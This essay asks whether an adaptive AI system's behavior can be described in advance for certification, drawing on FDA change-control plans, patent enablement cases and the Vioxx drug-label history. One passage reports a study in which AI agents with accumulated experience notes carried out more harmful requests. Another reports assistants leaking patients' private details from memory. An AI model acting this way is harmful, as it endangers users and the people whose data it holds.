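# Can an AI system's future behavior be described in advance well enough to certify it?

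## What a certificate of future behavior has to describe

Certification is a decision by an authorized body that a system meets stated requirements and that people may use it. The body decides with the evidence it has at the time, and people then rely on the decision for months or years. That is reasonable for a product that stays the same, but many AI systems change because their makers retrain them, suppliers replace parts of them, or they learn while in use. Certifying such a system requires an advance description, which states before deployment what the system will do, within what limits and under what conditions.

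For example, a regulator might approve monitoring software for intensive care in January. The software reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. If the maker retrains it on new patient records in June and sends the result to a hospital already using it, someone has to decide whether the January approval covers the new version.

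The alarm example comes from *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In the FDA's version, the maker has told the agency in advance which changes it might make, including reducing false alarms without lowering sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the alarm catches. The paper then describes two possible retrainings. In one, false alarms fall and sensitivity holds, so the maker may release the new version without further review. In the other, both figures stay the same, but the maker notices that the new version reaches that sensitivity 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable, and it wants to sell the alarm as a prediction. The FDA may want to review this version before its release, even though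 the error rates haven't changed, because the maker's advance description covered only the first change.

### The terms of an approval

In the second retraining, the maker wanted to change the alarm's intended use, which is the purpose, users and setting for which an authority assesses a product. EU law calls this the "intended purpose". FDA describes it using two factors borrowed from an international forum of device regulators. The first is the weight of the output in a medical decision, which can inform care, drive it, or amount to diagnosis or treatment. The second is how serious the patient's condition is. The alarm drives care in a critical condition, which puts it in the third of four risk categories. Intended use can change even when the software's analysis doesn't. For example, an app that describes skin lesions to dermatologists has a new intended use when its maker offers the same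 analysis directly to patients.

An operating envelope is narrower and more technical. It is the stated range of inputs, conditions and outputs within which a claim about a system holds. The alarm's envelope might be limited to adult patients, three signals from particular models of bedside monitor, and two possible outputs, alarm or silence. A patient with a pacemaker could fall outside the envelope even when the nurse is using the alarm for its approved purpose.

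The last basic term is the acceptance criterion, a test result, set in advance, that a system or a change must reach before release. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies such criteria each time someone retrains a medical model. The researchers tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original version had a sensitivity of 0.723. The software was set to reject any new version below 0.65 and to send any other version more than 0.015 below the original to clinicians for review. When the researchers added another hospital's records to the training data, sensitivity fell to 0.702, well above the floor but 0.021 below the original, so the software sent that version to review. It rejected a version trained on deliberately corrupted data, which reached 0.428. The thresholds were illustrative, and a real maker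 would have to derive its own from a hazard analysis. Developers need to set the criterion before the test because someone who has already seen 0.702 can argue that it is close enough.

### Why approval looks at a single moment

US regulators evaluate a device at a point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker who wants to change an authorized device generally has to file again.

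This makes sense for hardware. A hip implant sold in June has the same shape and alloy as the ones engineers tested in January, so tests on a few samples are good evidence about the rest. The authority can then focus on the factory and on reports of failures. Comparing devices also requires a fixed reference. Most AI devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), makers must compare the new device with the older one as FDA first authorized it, even if the older device's maker has since changed it under a plan FDA approved in advance.

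Other authorities make the same assumption. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* points out that the EU designed its device regulation for products that are static when certified, and that a significant change to the algorithm requires a new assessment. Regulators in China and Japan tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*.

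A locked model's parameters, the numbers set in training, do not change in use. In its glossary of digital health terms, the FDA adds that a locked model gives the same output each time it receives the same input. A typical image classifier does this, but a chatbot often does not, because it usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently even when its parameters have not changed.

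Afdideh and colleagues count more than 1,500 medical AI devices that FDA had cleared or authorized by June 2026, and they describe such products as generally locked after authorization. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had an approved plan for later changes. For the other 751, retraining that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness would generally require a new submission, which gives makers a reason not to retrain.

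### Five ways behavior changes after approval

An adaptive system is one whose behavior changes after deployment. The most familiar cause is retraining by the maker, as when the alarm's developer adds a year of hospital records and releases a second version. People choose the data, run the tests and decide on the release, so someone can hold the new version back before its release.

The hospital's supplier may have no such moment. Many products now send their requests to a large language model run by another company, which can replace that model. A tool that drafts discharge letters may then write differently on Tuesday than on Monday, though its maker has changed nothing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents that the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind the name several times. Behavior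 can also shift when the underlying model stays the same, because the supplier may rewrite the model's standing instructions, adjust a safety filter or route requests elsewhere. The effect can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early case from 2023, in which the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, with no change of version.

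In continuous learning, software changes the model automatically during use, without a human reviewing each change. For example, an alarm might adjust its threshold every night to suit the ward's recent patients. An examiner would then have either no distinct second version to examine or a new one every morning.

Stored memory is easier to overlook because the model's parameters stay fixed, so the model counts as locked under the usual definition. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI office assistant in a medical practice that keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's details into its reply, even though nobody attacked the system and no single step malfunctioned.

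Harmless memories can have a more general effect too. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) collect notes while doing ordinary work on websites, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, carried out 37% of the requests without the notes and 51% with the notes. To check whether the longer prompt caused the increase, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and the figure fell to 38%. The notes recorded how to complete tasks, and they seem to have made the agent more likely to act when it should have refused.

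The remaining cause is drift, a change in performance that happens because the inputs or surroundings changed, whether or not the model did. When a hospital opens a cardiac unit, for example, an alarm with a locked model is suddenly used on much sicker patients than those in its tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. Data drift is easier to detect because nobody needs to know the right answers. Afdideh and colleagues compared batches of patient records from two hospitals. With 500 patients in a batch, their check flagged every batch from the other hospital and none from the home hospital, but it cannot detect concept drift. FDA's database of adverse events won't reveal a slow decline either, because gradual loss of accuracy does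 not count as a reportable event.

These causes can act together, and observing the system may not be enough to tell them apart. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from the period before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information increased as the assistant's memory filled. They also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the mail was becoming more sensitive. The researchers could attribute part of the rise to memory only after they put a fixed set of questions to the assistant at different stages of its memory. A hospital that sees its alarm getting worse in June has a similar problem, and usually has no such experiment to help identify the cause.

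### Four things a description can describe

A statement made in January about the alarm can describe its outputs, its code and parameters, the procedure by which the code and parameters may change, or limits the alarm may not cross. The choice determines what someone has to find out in June.

| Object of the description | A possible January statement | What someone checks in June |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The alarm catches at least 72% of emergencies in adult patients | Test results for the new version |
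| Artifact | The approved alarm is this exact file | Whether the file is the same |
| Procedure for change | The maker may retrain on these kinds of records and must pass these tests before release | Records of what the maker did |
| Limits | The software may never silence the bedside monitor's own alarms | Whether anything now lets it do so |

If January's statement was about the artifact alone, the approval stopped applying when the file changed. If it was about one of the other three, the approval may still apply, depending on what the check finds.

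A description of outputs is closest to what patients and doctors care about, and it applies equally to a retrained model and to one that a supplier has swapped. But a test covers only a sample of cases on a given date. The FDA acknowledged in 2025 that current evaluation methods give a baseline but are not designed to predict behavior in changing real-world settings, as reported in Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025).

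A description of the artifact is far more exact, but it requires someone to inspect the artifact, and outsiders usually cannot inspect hosted models. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered version names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the company's safety evaluation. Even if the two models matched perfectly, the description would leave out two of the five causes of change: stored memory, which is separate from the parameters, and drift, which occurs outside the product. The system's behavior can therefore change while the description of the artifact remains fully accurate.

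A procedure can cover versions that do not exist yet. FDA's 2019 proposal asked makers to state what they intended the algorithm to become as it learned and how it would learn while remaining safe. *Layered Mutability* (2026) makes a similar division for agents with memory. It recommends separating authorization to act from authorization "to become", with rules for which internal changes an agent may undergo and how fast. However, a procedure binds only those who have agreed to follow it, and that may not include outside suppliers.

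Limits leave most of the behavior undescribed. The statement in the table would hold for an alarm that learns every night, whatever it learns, as long as it can't control the monitor's own alarms. It would also hold for an alarm that never sounds. A certifier will therefore normally want some statement about outputs as well, and real descriptions tend to combine the four kinds. For instance, the sepsis thresholds of Afdideh and colleagues are statements about outputs within a procedure for change.

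Patent law, drug labeling, aviation and medical regulation all describe things that nobody fully knows yet, and they differ mainly in which of the four objects they rely on. A patent claim can define an antibody purely by what it does. A drug label describes effects, and the manufacturer revises it as reports arrive. Under the EU's AI Act, changes planned at the first assessment don't count as "substantial modifications", which require a new assessment. Engineers of adaptive flight controls have looked for limits that hold however the controller adapts.

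## Patent enablement: Amgen v. Sanofi and claims defined by function

A patent lets an inventor stop others, for a limited time, from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor publishes a description, called the specification, so that anyone can use the invention once the patent expires. US courts have enforced this bargain for more than 150 years, and they have often had to decide whether a specification supports everything the inventor claims. Some of the hardest cases involve inventions defined by what they do, which is also how people usually describe AI systems.

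Enablement is the inventor's duty to disclose enough for a skilled person to make and use everything claimed. It comes from section 112(a) of the US patent statute (Title 35 of the US Code), which requires a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms". Congress imposed a similar duty in the first Patent Act, in 1790. The claims are numbered sentences that define what belongs to the inventor, so a court judging enablement compares how much the inventor claims with how much the specification teaches. Section 112(a) also separately requires a written description showing that applicants invented what they claim, as the patent lawyers Rao and Hopfinger explain in *Disclosing the undisclosable* (2026).

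### Amgen's 26 antibodies

The leading recent case is the US Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al.* (2023). Amgen and Sanofi sell competing drugs for high LDL cholesterol. Receptors remove LDL from the blood, and a protein called PCSK9 destroys those receptors. Both drugs are antibodies, proteins that attach to a specific target. They attach to a "sweet spot" of 15 of PCSK9's 692 amino acids, which keeps PCSK9 away from the receptors. In 2011 each company obtained a patent on its own antibody, identified by its amino acid sequence, and neither patent was in dispute.

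Amgen obtained two more patents in 2014. The claims at issue covered every antibody that binds to particular amino acids in the sweet spot and blocks PCSK9 from binding to the receptors, whatever its sequence. The specification gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies, but the class included a vast number of others, with at least millions of candidates. When Amgen sued Sanofi for infringement, Sanofi replied that Amgen had not taught anyone how to make the rest.

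Amgen answered that scientists could make the claimed antibodies by following either of two methods in its specification. The first, the "roadmap", was to generate a range of antibodies in the lab, then test which ones bind to PCSK9, which of those bind to the sweet spot, and which of those block PCSK9 from binding to the receptors. The second, "conservative substitution", was to take an antibody that works, swap some of its amino acids for others with similar properties, and test whether the new antibody works too.

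Both methods end with a test because changing a single amino acid can alter an antibody's shape and function, and scientists cannot always predict how. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Amgen and described the methods as "little more than two research assignments". It borrowed a comparison from a group of law professors, who described a lock with 100 tumblers that each have 20 positions, which makes about 10^130 combinations. An inventor finds 26 that open the lock, claims every combination that opens it, and tells everyone else to try combinations at random and write down the ones that work. Following those instructions would produce more working combinations, but only through trial and error.

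The Court agreed with Amgen that enablement does not depend on how long it would take to make every member of a class. But Amgen's specification gave no way to tell a working antibody from a useless one without making and testing it.

### Claiming more and enabling more

The Court stated its rule as "The more one claims, the more one must enable", and found it in much older cases. Samuel Morse described a telegraph and then claimed every use of electric current to print characters at a distance, however anyone achieved it. The Court upheld his claims to the equipment he had designed and rejected the broad one. In a 1928 case, a company had invented a starch glue for wood veneer and claimed all starch glues with substantially the same properties as animal glue. Its specification described the starch by its use, so a gluemaker had to experiment to find out which starches qualified.

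The most useful of the old cases for AI is *Incandescent Lamp*, from 1895. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a conductor of carbonized paper, and they claimed all carbonized "fibrous or textile material". They accused Thomas Edison of infringement because his lamp used bamboo. Most fibrous materials didn't work, and Edison had found bamboo only after a long search. The Court said the broad claim might have been acceptable if Sawyer and Man had disclosed a quality common to these materials that made them suitable for lamps. Edison's bamboo worked because its fibers ran more nearly parallel than those of other species. If Sawyer and Man had discovered this, a lampmaker could have used it to choose among untried materials.

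*Amgen* keeps this exception. A few examples may be enough if the specification also discloses a "general quality" that runs through the class and makes its members fit for the purpose. Without such a quality, a claim to even a small class can fail. In another 1928 case, about chemicals for treating rubber, the Court rejected a claim to a class of only 50 to 100 substances because the specification named nothing that made all of them effective.

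Inventors may also leave readers to make some adjustments. In *Wood v. Underhill* (1846), a patent for making bricks from clay and coal dust gave a general rule for the proportions and two alternatives for unusual clays. The Court upheld it, although brickmakers would occasionally have to vary the mix. They could start from a roughly correct recipe, but Amgen's readers had to start from candidate antibodies that might not work at all.

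### How much experimenting is too much

For decades, US courts have allowed a patent to require some experimenting by its readers, as long as it is not "undue". *In re Wands* (1988), a decision by the US appeals court that hears patent cases, the Federal Circuit, set out eight factors for deciding whether experimenting is undue. Jack Wands and his colleagues had developed a hepatitis B test that uses IgM antibodies. Their broadest claim covered the test with any laboratory-made IgM antibody that binds strongly enough to a protein on the virus's surface. The patent office accepted that the methods for making such antibodies were known but considered the results too unreliable.

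| Factor | How it applied to the hepatitis test |
|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | The inventors carried out the whole process three times and found a suitable antibody each time |
| Guidance in the specification | Detailed, including how to immunize the mice |
| Working examples | Yes |
| Nature of the invention | Researchers in this field expect to screen many cell lines to find a useful one |
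| State of the prior art | All the methods needed were well known |
| Skill of people in the field | High |
| Predictability | Disputed: a success rate of 44% or 2.8% |
| Breadth of the claims | Any IgM antibody above a stated binding strength |

The two success rates came from the same experiments. Wands's team had produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound well in a first screening. It froze 134 of them and analyzed the other nine further, finding four that met the claims. The inventors counted this as four successes out of nine, while the patent office counted it as four out of 143. The court sided with the inventors because, on the office's count, researchers would make their results look less predictable by saving cell lines they had not analyzed further. Judge Pauline Newman, dissenting in part, thought four examples were too few to support the whole class. She also noted the office's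 point that nobody had shown the nine to be a random sample.

A similar disagreement can arise over a model whose developer has tested it on only a small share of possible inputs. The untested inputs are neither failures nor successes. Leaving candidates untested did little harm to Wands, because a reader who needs one good antibody can keep screening until one turns up. The user of a medical chatbot can't do that, because their question may be one of the untested inputs.

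The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) tell examiners to keep using the Wands factors after *Amgen* and to apply the ruling in every field of technology. They describe a later case, *Medytox v. Galderma*, about a patent claim to a botulinum toxin treatment to which at least 50% of patients respond. The Federal Circuit read the claim as covering response rates up to 100%, and upheld a finding that skilled readers could not have achieved rates above 62% without undue experimentation. Because the patent owner claimed rights over the higher rates too, it had to teach people how to achieve them. A regulator would instead read "at least 50%" as a minimum that the maker has to meet.

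In April 2026 the Federal Circuit also distinguished claiming a class from claiming a use for it. In *Teva v. Eli Lilly*, it upheld Teva's claims to treating patients with a known class of antibodies that block CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the court said the case would have resembled *Amgen* if Teva had claimed the antibodies themselves.

### Depositing what words cannot describe

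Even a very detailed description of a cell line may not give readers a way to obtain it. Patent law therefore lets inventors deposit a sample with a recognized collection, which supplies it to the public after the patent issues. Under the Budapest Treaty, one deposit satisfies the requirements of every member country, according to IPWatchdog's *Biological Deposits in Patent Applications* (2024).

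The hepatitis case shows the limits of a deposit. Wands's team had deposited one cell line, 1F8. The examiner accepted that the public could use it to run the test, but said that a single line did not enable claims to the whole class. The inventors did not contest this.

The deposit also has to match the written description. In a 1991 decision, published as EPO (1993), a European Patent Office board of appeal considered a mouse antibody patented by Ortho. Ortho had described the antibody by the human blood cells it reacts with, and had deposited the cells that produce it. Its opponents obtained samples and argued that the antibodies from them did not bind as described. They also said that none of them could produce the antibody from the first sample they requested. The board found the disclosure insufficient because the deposited culture did not correspond to the written description. It added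 that a deposit number with no corresponding description would not be enough either.

Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal (2025) suggest a similar system for AI in *The AI black box issue and patent disclosure*. Applicants could confidentially give the patent office their training data, model parameters or a working copy of the model. Examiners or outside auditors could then reproduce the results without publishing the material.

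Such a deposit would be useful to a certifier because a description of the training process does not determine the resulting model. Rao and Hopfinger point out that running the same code on the same data twice can produce models that perform differently. A copy of the parameters identifies which model the maker means, and people can copy a file exactly, which Ortho's opponents could not do with its cells. If the hospital's alarm began to perform badly in June, an investigator could run January's version on June's patients to see whether it would have done better. For others to reproduce a chatbot, the maker would also have to deposit its standing instructions, safety filters and settings.

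But the parameters are a very long list of numbers, and an examiner would have to run the model to learn how it responds to an input that nobody has tried. The deposit would also have the same limitation as the 1F8 cell line, since it would represent one version of the model and not later ones. Because Bonadio and colleagues propose a confidential deposit, far fewer people could test the model than can order a sample from a cell collection.

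Another of their proposals addresses the missing explanation more directly. An applicant would build a simple model, such as a decision tree, that approximates the complex one and shows the main rules behind its outputs. This is an attempt to find something like the general quality in *Incandescent Lamp*. But the simple model could agree with the original on ordinary cases and miss the rare ones in which the original does harm.

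### What patent offices ask of machine learning

European patent law's version of enablement is called sufficiency of disclosure. The best-known AI case is the EPO's *T 161/18*, about a neural network that converts a blood pressure curve measured away from the heart into the pressure in the aorta. The applicant had written that the training data should cover a wide range of patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, but did not identify which input data would be suitable or provide a single suitable dataset. The board of appeal concluded that a skilled person could not reproduce the training and therefore could not carry out the invention. The board raised this objection itself; the examiners had refused the application for lack of an inventive step, as Hagel notes in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*.

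The decision does not require applicants to publish their datasets. Under current EPO guidelines, they must disclose the characteristics of the training data needed to reproduce the claimed effect, unless a skilled person could work these out, according to Baker Botts' *Navigating the new landscape of AI patent protection*. The law firm also describes T 1669/21, an October 2024 decision in which a board wanted details of the model's structure and learning procedure and found that merely mentioning machine learning was inadequate. How much detail is enough still depends on the case. CMS's *Brevity versus giving away the crown jewels* reports that the boards declined to set general criteria for machine learning in both T 161/18 and a second decision. China's patent office has similarly said that a skilled person cannot recreate a model without a clear description of its training data, according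 to JD Supra's *Taking a Cue from the "Unpredictable Arts"*.

In the United States, much of the guidance comes from the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which reviews examiners' decisions. Rao and Hopfinger compare two of its 2021 rulings on written description. In *Ex parte Kirti*, the applicant had disclosed the model type, training method, inputs and desired outputs for a model that sorts users into groups. The board accepted this because training such a model was routine. In *Ex parte Allen*, the applicant claimed software that scores a patient's medications and decides which to remove from a list, but had not explained how the software calculates or weighs the scores. The board rejected the claims because the scoring was the new part, and the applicant had described only the desired result.

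The board was stricter in *Ex parte Lev* (2024), an enablement case about detecting anomalies with a generative adversarial network (two neural networks that train against each other). The technique was well known, with more than 10,000 results on Google Scholar. The applicants argued that they had to explain only their new way of handling the data and could treat the network as a black box. The board disagreed and upheld the rejection. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the network's layout and its loss function (the formula that measures error during training).

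Examiners can also demand too much disclosure. In January 2026 the board reversed the rejection of a patent application for using machine learning with sonar, *Ex parte Husain*, because the examiner had set too high a standard for both written description and enablement, according to Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements*. Disclosure is also not the only requirement. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled against two dental machine learning patents, finding that their claims described deep learning too generically to be eligible for a patent, as Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) explains.

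In these disclosure cases, the patent offices mostly required applicants to explain how to build the model. Someone with a specification that met the standard in *T 161/18* could train a network to estimate aortic pressure, but might still have little idea how it would perform on a patient unlike those in the training data.

### Is a safety claim like a patent claim?

Suppose a company states that its medical chatbot never gives dangerous advice, and supports this with 5,000 test conversations that doctors judged harmless. Like Amgen's claim, the statement covers an open class, here every reply the chatbot could give to any message, and describes its members by what they do or, in this case, don't do. The test conversations correspond to Amgen's 26 antibodies. If someone asks about the remaining conversations, the company can offer to run more and have doctors read the results, which corresponds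 to Amgen's roadmap. By the standard in *Amgen*, the company has supported its claim only for the 5,000 conversations it tested.

A developer could do better by disclosing a general quality, such as a property that rules out dangerous advice. A chatbot that can only return entries from a clinic's list of phone numbers and opening hours has one, because no reply can contain medical advice, whatever the patient types. Naming a property that rules out dangerous advice in untested conversations is much harder for a model that composes its own replies. Training a model to be careful makes dangerous replies less likely, but it does not identify in advance which replies will be safe.

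The company could also narrow its claim, as patent applicants do. Amgen's description was good enough for the 26 antibodies it covered, and a patent on even one successful drug can be very valuable. But a safety claim that covers only 5,000 past conversations does little for a patient who is about to start a new one. A useful safety claim has to extend beyond its examples, and how far test results support that is partly a question of statistics.

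The patent standard is in some respects looser than a certifier's would be. A claim can survive even if some of what it covers does not work, as long as readers can avoid those cases without undue experimentation. The EPO describes a case about a table for sorting harvested grapes, in which the opponents objected that no real table lets only the grapes through its openings. The board answered that a skilled person would understand "only" to allow for occasional failures, since no mechanical device works every time. If a company said its AI system would "never" do something, a patient would not want that word to allow for occasional failures.

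Amgen's roadmap also seems to work better as a procedure for changing a product than as a description of a class. A maker who retrains an alarm tests each new version and releases it only if it passes, so patients never encounter the versions that fail. But the test covers only some of the inputs the new version will receive, so even when a version passes, the certifier must still assess a claim about an open class of inputs. An antibody is easier to test, because a lab can establish whether it blocks PCSK9, and another batch of the same antibody should block it too.

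The larger difference is that enablement was never meant to establish safety. The Federal Circuit's *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026) shows that the two questions are separate. Wyeth had patented a way of treating drug-resistant lung cancer with a daily "unit dosage", which it defined as a quantity calculated to produce the desired effect. Its specification contained test-tube results for three compounds and a projected range of about 1 to 1,000 milligrams a day. A jury awarded Wyeth $107.5 million, but the trial judge held the claims invalid and the Federal Circuit agreed. One of the inventors had testified that the concentrations in the patents were five times higher than doctors could give patients.

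The court stressed that it was not holding Wyeth to the FDA's standards for safety or efficacy. It accepted that inventors may claim a range of doses without clinical data and leave safety to the FDA. The evidence of toxicity mattered because Wyeth had claimed doses for patients, and its test-tube results did not show readers which doses patients could take. A certifier could reasonably make the same objection to a chatbot that its maker has tested only on exam questions. But if Wyeth had explained how to find a workable dose, its patents could have met the enablement requirement before anyone had shown that the treatment was safe enough to sell. Likewise, a company could write an enabling specification for a chatbot that regularly gives dangerous advice.

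Examiners also judge enablement by whether the application contained enough information on its filing date. A fixed date suits an antibody, because an antibody with a given sequence will still be the same when the patent expires. A chatbot's maker, however, could file a complete specification in January, deposit the parameters with it, and replace the model in June. The patent could remain valid and its description of the January model accurate, but customers would be using a different model.

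## Drug labels: rofecoxib and a description that is revised after approval

A prescription drug's description usually changes while the drug itself does not, unlike a chatbot, which can change without its maker updating the description. A tablet sold today contains the same molecule as one sold five years ago, but its label may have gained a warning because researchers have learned more about the molecule's effects on people. "Label" here means the prescribing information, a long document for doctors that the manufacturer drafts and the FDA approves together with the drug.

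### What a US drug label contains

Section 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets out what a manufacturer must include. These are the main sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The most serious risks, particularly of death or serious injury, if the FDA requires a box |
| Indications and usage | The diseases or symptoms the drug treats, with any limits on which patients the evidence covers |
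| Dosage | Recommended doses and, where appropriate, the dose above which nobody has established safety |
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit |
| Warnings and precautions | Other serious reactions and hazards, and what to do about them |
| Adverse reactions | Side effects and how often they occurred |
| Use in specific populations | What researchers know about groups such as pregnant women, children and older patients |

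The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what it wants to put on the label. It generally needs well-controlled studies to list a use. It can add a warning if there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, even if nobody has proved that it does. A contraindication must be based on a known hazard, so a manufacturer can't exclude a group of patients on theoretical grounds alone.

Most statements on a drug label describe outputs, such as how often something happened to people who took a certain dose. A manufacturer can make them without knowing why the drug works. A 2016 label for rofecoxib in the FDA's files describes the mechanism of the drug, and of similar painkillers, as "not completely understood". This makes drug labels an attractive model for describing AI systems, since developers can often measure what a system does long before they can explain it.

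### Rofecoxib from approval to withdrawal

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2 at normal doses. When the FDA (1999) announced the approval, it said people hoped such drugs would have a lower risk of some side effects, particularly in the stomach.

In its approval letter, the FDA accepted rofecoxib for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. The first label carried the usual warning about ulcers and bleeding but none about heart attacks. The agency told Merck that it would treat as misleading any advertising that used the drug's effect on COX-2 to suggest more safety than clinical studies had shown. It also noted that new information might require a revised label.

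About 5,000 patients had taken rofecoxib in the studies before approval, and the data did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke, according to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). But the data were weak evidence either way. *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, in the trade publication The Pink Sheet, reported that the agency's medical reviewers had found it hard to draw conclusions from so few events at varying doses and lengths of treatment. Psaty (2004) testified to the US Senate that researchers can test relief from arthritis pain on a few hundred patients in six weeks, but often need thousands of patients and several years to judge the effect on heart attacks.

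Two larger trials supplied most of the later evidence. Neither had heart attacks as its main subject.

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Compare stomach safety | Prevent new colon polyps |
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 who had had colon polyps |
| Daily dose of rofecoxib | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen, an older painkiller | Placebo |
| Length of treatment | Median of 9 months | Three years planned |
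| Patients with confirmed clotting events | 45 on rofecoxib, 19 on naproxen | 46 on rofecoxib, 26 on placebo |
| Heart attacks | 20 and 4 | 21 and 9 |
| Heart attacks per 100 patient-years | 0.74 and 0.15 | 0.69 and 0.27 |

VIGOR, which Merck submitted to the FDA in June 2000, showed the stomach benefit the company wanted. Ulcers, bleeding and similar problems affected 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. The heart attacks were harder to interpret, because the dose was twice the highest recommended for long-term use and the trial had no placebo group. Naproxen makes blood clot less easily, so the difference in heart attacks might have come from naproxen preventing them rather than rofecoxib causing them. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Topol (2004) described how Merck-sponsored educational events promoted this explanation.

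*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a pooled analysis published in *The Lancet* in 2004, found that naproxen's protective effect was too small to explain the VIGOR result. It also found that by the end of 2000, the combined randomized trials already showed more than twice as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with the comparison treatments.

The published VIGOR paper had also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), writing on behalf of the journal that had published the paper, reported that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

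The label did not change until April 2002. US Representative Henry Waxman reconstructed the negotiations from company and FDA documents in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (2005). By his account, the FDA first proposed a warning that included the fivefold difference in heart attacks. Merck resisted for about six months and got the information moved to "Precautions", a less prominent section. (FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) later combined "Warnings" and "Precautions" for newer drugs.) The FDA also wanted a graph showing the gap between the groups widening over time, but the final label did not include it.

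A letter to doctors from a Merck vice president, Yates (2002), quotes the new label. The label gave the figures of 45 and 19 events from VIGOR, along with results from two placebo-controlled studies of elderly patients, in which 21 patients on rofecoxib and 35 on placebo had serious cardiovascular events. It described the significance of the findings as "unknown". The figures were accurate, but doctors had to decide which study to believe. Waxman found that Merck used this uncertainty in 2003, when it told sales staff to quote the word "unknown" if doctors asked about a new study linking the drug to heart attacks. A later pooled analysis, which Medical Xpress (2009) summarized, put the increase in cardiovascular events and deaths at 39% by the month of the label change.

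APPROVe removed much of the doubt because it used a placebo and the recommended dose. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported 1.50 clotting events per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 with placebo. Merck stopped the trial on September 30, 2004, about two months early, and withdrew the drug worldwide the same day. Bresalier and colleagues had planned from the start to monitor cardiovascular events, so Topol was a little unfair when he wrote that the discovery happened only "by happenstance" in a trial about polyps.

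The FDA told patients that the risk to any one of them was very small. In the APPROVe trial, patients taking Vioxx had about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 people. More than two million people were taking the drug when Merck withdrew it, so the same rate would mean about 14,000 extra events a year among them, although many would have taken it only briefly.

Bresalier and colleagues also wrote that the added risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If that had been right, a label could have allowed shorter courses. In 2006 they corrected the paper because they had not used the statistical test it described. That test gave weaker evidence that the risk changed over time, and they withdrew the statement about 18 months.

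### What a trial with no bad events leaves possible

Some harms are so rare that no patient in a trial experiences them. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none develops liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it smaller still. Statisticians therefore take 1 in 1,000 as the highest rate reasonably compatible with the trial, at 95% confidence. For any large number of patients n with no cases, the limit is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

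The rule also applies to the medical chatbot with 5,000 harmless test conversations. Its true rate of dangerous advice could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would mean 600 dangerous replies in a million conversations a day. Even this limit holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations patients will have. A developer who writes its own test questions doesn't have such a sample.

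Heart attacks are harder to link to a drug than liver failure because many people have them without taking any drug. At the rates in APPROVe, 1,000 patients taking rofecoxib for six months would have three or four heart attacks, and 1,000 taking a placebo would have one or two. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. It is similarly hard to tell whether an AI system that gives advice on a disease has harmed its users, since some of them would have got worse anyway.

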